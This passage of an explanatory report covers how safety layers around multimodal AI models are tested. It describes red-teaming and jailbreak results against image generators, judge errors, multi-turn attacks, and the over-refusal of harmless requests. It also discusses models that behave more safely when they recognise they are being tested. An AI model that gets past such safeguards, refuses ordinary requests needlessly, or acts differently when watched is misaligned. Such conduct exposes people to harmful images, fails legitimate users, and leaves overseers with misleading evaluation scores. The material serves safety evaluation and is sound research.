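This check needs data that was not used to set the thresholds or to choose between candidate settings. As with the robot thresholds, the guarantee fails if conditions change, for example when attackers adopt new methods. The guarantee has also not yet been tested at a realistic safety limit, because Sun and colleagues' main results are for question answering with an allowed error rate of 45%.

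### Layers around an image generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, gives results for a multimodal system with several layers. A request goes through three checks:

1. **Before the image system.** Language models check the request against OpenAI's policies and refuse it if it breaks them. In the previous version, from April, OpenAI used safety classifiers for this.
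2. **Before generation.** A multimodal model trained to reason about safety policies checks all the text and images going into the generator.
3. **After generation.** The same multimodal model checks the finished image before the user can see it.

The second check can in principle detect joint risk, such as an ordinary photograph of a real person paired with an editing instruction that is harmful only when applied to that photograph. The third uses new information, so it can find harm that nobody could have predicted from the request. But the same model does both checks, so an error in how it interprets the policy could cause it to miss the same case twice.

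OpenAI tested the complete system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images:

| Outcome | Images 2.0 (previous version) | Images 2.5, Flare model | Images 2.5, Sunburst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Safe image | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |

The checks on Sunburst stopped about 95% of unsafe images, assuming every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced one. The true share may be lower, because some might have produced safe images. The differences between the three models in unsafe images shown are not statistically significant.

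Results in individual categories differed widely from the overall figures. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe image for only 10.4% of prompts, and the system blocked 89.1%. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the system blocked only 10.2%, and this category had the highest share of unsafe images shown, at 2.86%. The share for extremism was zero, but the published percentages imply that this category had only 39 prompts.

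These prompts were deliberately difficult, so 1.09% is not the share of unsafe images in ordinary use. The test also contains no acceptable requests, so it can't show how many of those the layers block.

The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested the safeguards on GPT-4o's image generation. External testers tried to get round them, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. It ran the test first with only prompt and output blocking, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

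| Layers | Unsafe output | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Blocking and chat model refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe outputs, but more than doubled the refusals of acceptable requests. Ordinary users would probably have met fewer refusals, because the test came from conversations with people attacking the system. The extra refusals might be justified for preventing sexual images of children but not mild violence, so operators should weigh the reduction in unsafe outputs against the added refusals for each category of harm.

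### Which layer refused

When a system has a guard in front of a model that can also refuse, a low attack success rate doesn't show which of them is responsible. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (August 2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separate the two by counting. A blocked request never reaches the model, and the user gets a fixed message instead, so the tester can count those messages exactly. A judge then counts the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. The guard's share is

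$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

The researchers tested WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open multimodal models, using 100 harmful prompts in each setting.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, with the harmful request in the image | 0 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 41–45% |
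| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in real use, because no attacker would supply the undisguised request. But it can occur in a test if the tester's software mistakenly gives the guard the benchmark's original wording, which makes the guard look far more effective than it is.

When the request was in the image, InternVL3-8B refused 91 of 100 requests behind a text-only guard and 100 of 100 behind a multimodal guard. Despite these similar totals, the text-only guard blocked none of the requests and the multimodal guard blocked 99. This difference mattered for Pixtral-12B, which refuses less often. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the multimodal guard.

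A high share of refusals doesn't prove that the guard made the system safer, because the guard acts first and is credited with blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose that a model refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests by itself. A guard blocks 60, including 50 of those 70, and the model refuses the other 20. The guard's share is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but it has added only 10 refusals. To measure what a guard adds, testers have to run the same requests with and without it.

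Test suites also have to include harmless requests. In one set of experiments by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, the defence with the best safety results on Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of the harmless requests.

### From a failure to a new test

The three methods fit together as one procedure:

1. Run a test suite on the complete system to find failures, and record the verdict of every layer.
2. Use counterfactual pairs to find out which input and which layer caused each failure.
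3. Correct the fault, and set the thresholds on data that played no part in the correction.
4. Test the complete system again on new cases.
5. Turn incidents from live use into new counterfactual pairs, and add them to the suite.

Suppose that the operator of a cooking assistant uses a probe as the first stage of a cascade and a multimodal guard as the second. The suite shows that the assistant sometimes explains how to serve spoiled food. The operator collects 200 groups of four cases, each with a spoiled and a fresh version of a dish and a request to serve or describe it. For this test the guard checks every case, including those the probe wouldn't have passed on. The results might look like this:

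| Photograph and request | Probe passes on | Guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled, serve | 70 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Spoiled, describe | 60 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Fresh, serve | 8 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Fresh, describe | 6 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

In use, the cascade would catch at most 70 of the 200 dangerous cases, so improving only the guard would achieve little. Changing the food in the photograph affects both monitors much more than changing the request from "serve" to "describe", so lowering their thresholds would block many more people who only want to know what is in the picture.

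The guard missed 80 dangerous cases. To find out why, the operator separately asks it whether the food in each photograph is spoiled. If it answers correctly for 50 of them, it recognised the spoilage but didn't connect it with the request, so it needs training examples that show the same photograph with different requests. In the other 30 it didn't recognise the spoilage, so it needs more photographs of subtle spoilage or a higher image resolution.

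For the correction, the operator can split the groups as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues split their data, with 60% for training, 20% for setting thresholds and 20% for the final test. All photographs of one dish stay in the same part, so that memorised photographs can't raise the score. The operator first sets the probe's threshold low enough to send nearly all the dangerous cases to the guard, then checks on ordinary traffic how much work this creates for the guard.

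The operator needs two separate sets of harmless cases to set the guard's threshold. Ordinary cooking requests show how often the guard will interrupt users. The harmless members of each group show whether the guard can distinguish serving from describing, but these cases are much rarer in real use. If the operator mixed the two sets, the threshold would depend on the arbitrary proportions of the mixture.

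The final test then has 40 groups. Even if the system catches all 40 dangerous cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. A result like this is enough to confirm a large improvement, but showing 99% recall would take about 300 dangerous cases without a miss.

Some weeks later, a user sends a photograph of a bulging tin, asks for a recipe, and gets one. The user notices the danger and reports it. The operator finds from the records that the probe didn't pass the request on. The operator then builds a new group from the case, with a bulging tin, a normal tin, a request for a recipe and a request for a description. The operator adds the reported case to the permanent suite and different photographs of damaged tins to the training data.

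Reports reveal only the harm that somebody noticed. To find more of the probe's misses, the operator can also send the guard a random 1% of the requests that the probe didn't pass on. In a cascade that normally passes on 5.5% of traffic, this increases the guard's workload by about a sixth. Any requests the guard flags in that sample are candidates for the next round of tests, but requests that both monitors miss will go unnoticed unless a person finds them.

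## How well test results predict behaviour in use

A test score measures one version of a system on one set of cases, as scored by one judge. In use, people send other requests, the developer updates the model, and nobody scores most of the answers. A test could also miss a failure because it had too few cases.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose that a system fails at a true rate $p$ and that the $n$ test cases are independent. The chance that it passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

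$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. It is slightly too high for small tests.

| Cases, all passed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 39 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The row for 39 cases applies to ChatGPT Images 2.5. In OpenAI's test, neither of the new models showed an unsafe image for any extremism prompt. The system card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the reported percentages fit 39, with 33 safe images and 6 blocked prompts. That would mean the true rate on prompts like these could be as high as 7.4%. The percentages also fit 78 prompts, which would lower the limit to 3.8%.

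The previous version's rate of 2.56% would be one unsafe image in 39, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 11.6%, so the drop from 2.56% to zero is very weak evidence of improvement.

These limits also assume that the cases are independent, so they would be higher if some of the 39 prompts were rewordings of the same request.

### Different traffic and untested combinations

An overall failure rate depends on the mixture of requests. If $w_c$ is the share of requests in category $c$ and $f_c$ is the failure rate in that category, the overall rate is

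$$f = \sum_c w_c f_c$$

Sunburst, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, showed an unsafe image for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 2.86% of those about wrongdoing. Its overall rate was 1.09%, but it would be 1.69% if traffic were split equally between those two categories. The rates within each category can also differ in use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts.

Real harmful requests are often much simpler than the ones in adversarial suites. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* describes an experiment in which the non-profit AI Forensics put up pages that looked like image-editing tools but didn't work. In seven days, the pages received more than 1,000 prompts and image uploads. Of these, 73% involved sexual content, and 83% of the sexual ones tried to undress or sexualise someone. Many people asked directly, without trying to get round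 any safeguard. Results from a suite of elaborate jailbreaks would have been poor predictors of how a model handled those requests, although visitors to such pages aren't typical ChatGPT users.

A test can also leave out the one combination of factors on which a model fails. MMJailBench has 540 combinations of harm domain, framing, image and carrier. If a model always failed on one of them, a random sample of 300 cases would have a 57% chance of omitting it. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each combination, a tester would need about 300 passes in each, or more than 160,000 cases in total.

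*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* used 36,000 generated pictures to study classifiers that block sexual and other prohibited images. It found that changing harmless parts of an image could make a classifier miss prohibited content that it would otherwise catch. A test set with plain backgrounds would overstate how well such a classifier works on crowded scenes.

### Differences between the tested system and the product

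Resizing can remove the detail that makes a picture dangerous. If a service shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, writing that was 24 pixels high shrinks to 6 and is probably unreadable. A benchmark of small, sharp pictures wouldn't reveal the problem. A monitor and the model it protects may also receive different versions of the same photograph, so that only one of them can read a warning label. Compression can make a laboratory test overstate the danger, because it can destroy the finely tuned pixel changes that some attacks need. Testers can avoid both errors by uploading their cases through the product.

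The same model can also have different safeguards in different products. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that the image models ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Recraft v4 refused to make fake identity documents for children in their consumer apps, but made them through the developer interface. AI or Not sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, so it benefits from alarming results, but other testers could easily repeat this comparison.

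Some developers deliberately test a model without part of the product it runs in. Anthropic tested how Claude responds to single messages about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt used in the Claude app. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly risky requests. Testing without the system prompt shows the model's own tendencies more clearly, but the score doesn't measure how the app responds.

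A single setting can change a test result completely. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against an open image generator with a lenient moderation filter, and 13.0% of the resulting images broke the rules. When they tightened the filter's threshold without changing the generator, the rate fell to 0%. Loosening a threshold could have the opposite effect, so an operator who does this after the test, perhaps because users complain about refusals, can no longer rely on the score.

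Updates have the same effect. OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, so test results for 2.5 applied to the newest version for only eight weeks.

### Judge errors on images

Kharlapenko and colleagues, of the security company White Circle, also checked how well automated judges recognise prohibited images by comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels for about 1,300 generated images. The table gives the results for nudity in images from DALL·E 3, a 2023 OpenAI model.

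| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, a nudity detector | 67% | 8% |
| InternVL2, a general model | 35% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria | 67% | 70% |

Earlier studies had relied on judges like the first two. One attack method had a success rate of 100% when scored by its own judge and 0% when scored by Gemini. Test results can therefore overstate a danger as well as understate it.

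Even with Gemini as the judge, human review cut the success rate in the researchers' main test on DALL·E 3 from 24.4% to 13.3%. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because people probably checked only the images Gemini had flagged, and Gemini missed about 30% of the violations in the labelled sample. The human labels aren't entirely reliable either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, hate, suicide and self-injury.

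The choice of judge also matters more for some categories than others. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) applied two judges to the same attacks on an older open image model. One attack method's success rate on sexual content was 12.0% with one judge and 11.7% with the other. On self-harm, the rates were 26.7% and 4.3%.

### Refusal rates and single prompts

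A test can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and of how severe that harm would be.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how well a model behaves in use. A model that refuses every question about suicide would have an excellent refusal rate but fail people who need support. Anthropic, quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, calls declining to engage with a user in crisis a failure in itself. The company wants models to help with legitimate requests about biology and cybersecurity while withholding operational details that could enable harm. It recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it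 rejects harmless ones.

A low refusal rate can be just as misleading. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested how AI agents for scientific work respond to harmful requests. One agent, DrugAgent, explicitly refused only 8.7% of the requests, yet attacks on it succeeded just 1.3% of the time. In about 90% of cases it neither refused nor gave harmful help, so, as the study points out, neither rate can be calculated from the other.

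Anthropic also objects to tests that stop after one prompt. People often get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may still fail later in the conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless unless it is read with the others, which together show that the user is planning a scam.

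Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule raises the failure rate even when the conversation doesn't escalate, so scores for conversations can't be compared directly with scores for single messages. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing on each message, it fails in $1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9\%$ of five-message conversations.

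The technology company Cisco tested 15 leading closed models and found attack success rates of 2% to 65% with a single message and 8% to 88% over several turns. The two tests ranked the models differently, so an operator can't use single-message scores to choose the model that will be safest in conversation.

### A fixed and an adaptive test of the same models

OpenAI and White Circle both compared GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, the faster Images 2.5 model, with its predecessor. Their results point in opposite directions.

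| Test | GPT-Image-2 | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed, all categories | 1.64% | 1.41% |
| OpenAI, fixed, sexual content | 2.07% | 1.04% |
| White Circle, adaptive, nudity | 3.3% | 7.8% |

OpenAI ran a fixed list of prompts on the complete system and found no significant change in the share of unsafe images shown. White Circle used an automated search that adapts to each model. Its paper, *RISE*, gives the figure for GPT-Image-2. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that White Circle tested the newer models after finishing that work. The 7.8% figure comes from the news site EURweb. Google's image model showed a similar change, from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1.

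The 1.04% and the 7.8% aren't directly comparable, for several reasons:

- **Attempts:** White Circle generated three images per prompt and counted a success if any of them broke the rules. If the three results were independent, 7.8% per prompt would be about 2.7% per image.
- **Prompts:** OpenAI used the same prompts for both models, while White Circle searched for prompts that worked on each one.
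- **System:** OpenAI tested all the layers around the image models. White Circle used a public developer interface, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026), and that interface may not have the same checks.
- **Judge:** OpenAI relied on automated labels, which it says may contain errors. White Circle's 3.3% counts only violations that people confirmed.

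White Circle's two figures are easier to compare with each other, but the increase is still somewhat uncertain. The press reports leave out the number of prompts for Flare and whether people confirmed those results. GPT-Image-2's rate was 5.1% without human confirmation, so the increase is much smaller if the 7.8% is also unconfirmed. Searching each model separately can also succeed more often on one of them by chance.

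OpenAI's result is also weak evidence, because its sample was small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with 193 prompts, with four unsafe images from the old model and two from Flare. Under the statistical test that OpenAI used, an increase is significant only if the prompts that got worse outnumber those that got better by at least six. Flare would therefore have needed at least ten unsafe images, or 5.2%, for a significant increase. Even if the true rate had doubled, the test would probably not have shown a significant result.

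Both results can be right, since OpenAI may have become better at blocking familiar prompts while a new search found more unfamiliar ones that worked. Fixed lists of prompts quickly become less effective. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried prompts published by an earlier project, a few worked on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2, although their own search succeeded on both.

Nobody has established why the newer models did worse in the adaptive test. White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers prioritised capability over safety.

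### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share $r$ of the test cases and is always safe on those, but fails at rate $f$ on the others, as it would in ordinary use. The measured failure rate is

$$q = (1-r)f$$

If a model fails 5% of the time in use, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and passes all of those, its measured failure rate would be only 1%. Adding more cases of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but would not move the estimate closer to 5%.

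Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware that they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. That part of the report covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, including Anthropic's internal use of its models, and isn't evidence about how models respond to images, audio or video.

Multimodal tests could be easy for a model to recognise. Many use generated pictures, text on a plain background or photographs from well-known collections. Image size alone is enough to label most MSSBench examples correctly, and a model could in principle use similar cues to identify a benchmark.

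Counterfactual pairs would be a good way to test whether a benchmark's format affects how safely a model answers. A tester could present the same scene and question once in the benchmark's usual format and once as an ordinary phone photograph in the middle of a conversation. If the model gave more unsafe answers to the second version, that would suggest that the format matters. The tester would also need to ask the model what each picture shows, because the phone photograph might simply be harder for it to interpret.

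A model can also score well because the test cases were in its training data. Anthropic recommends new and varied cases to reduce this problem. New cases in the same style as the old ones would do less to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

### Checking predictions after release

The most direct evidence would come from a developer that predicted a failure rate from its tests, released the model, and compared the prediction with the failure rate in use. The studies above only compare tests with other tests, or automated judges with people.

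OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated ones, according to Business Standard. Tests on recorded incidents show whether a monitor would have caught known failures, but they leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

Outside testers also find failures after release. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC story on MyJoyOnline, reports that the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, to produce gory and sexualised images by slightly altering a popular, harmless-looking prompt. OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers said that further small changes still worked. The case shows that a serious failure remained after OpenAI's own testing, but not how often ordinary users encountered it.

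Independent reviewers may not have the data to check predictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

A developer could check its predictions by combining the monitor's flags with a random sample of unflagged requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests in a month and its monitor flags 500, of which reviewers confirm 300 as harmful. Reviewers then read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged requests, or about 1,000, could still be harmful. The true total is therefore between 300 and about 1,300.

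That range is enough to reject a prediction of 5,000 harmful requests, but it is too wide to distinguish a prediction of 400 from one of 1,200. Reading 30,000 unflagged requests without finding any harm would narrow it to between 300 and about 400. The developer would also have to record a separate prediction for each category and type of input before release, so that a good result for text couldn't hide a bad one for images.
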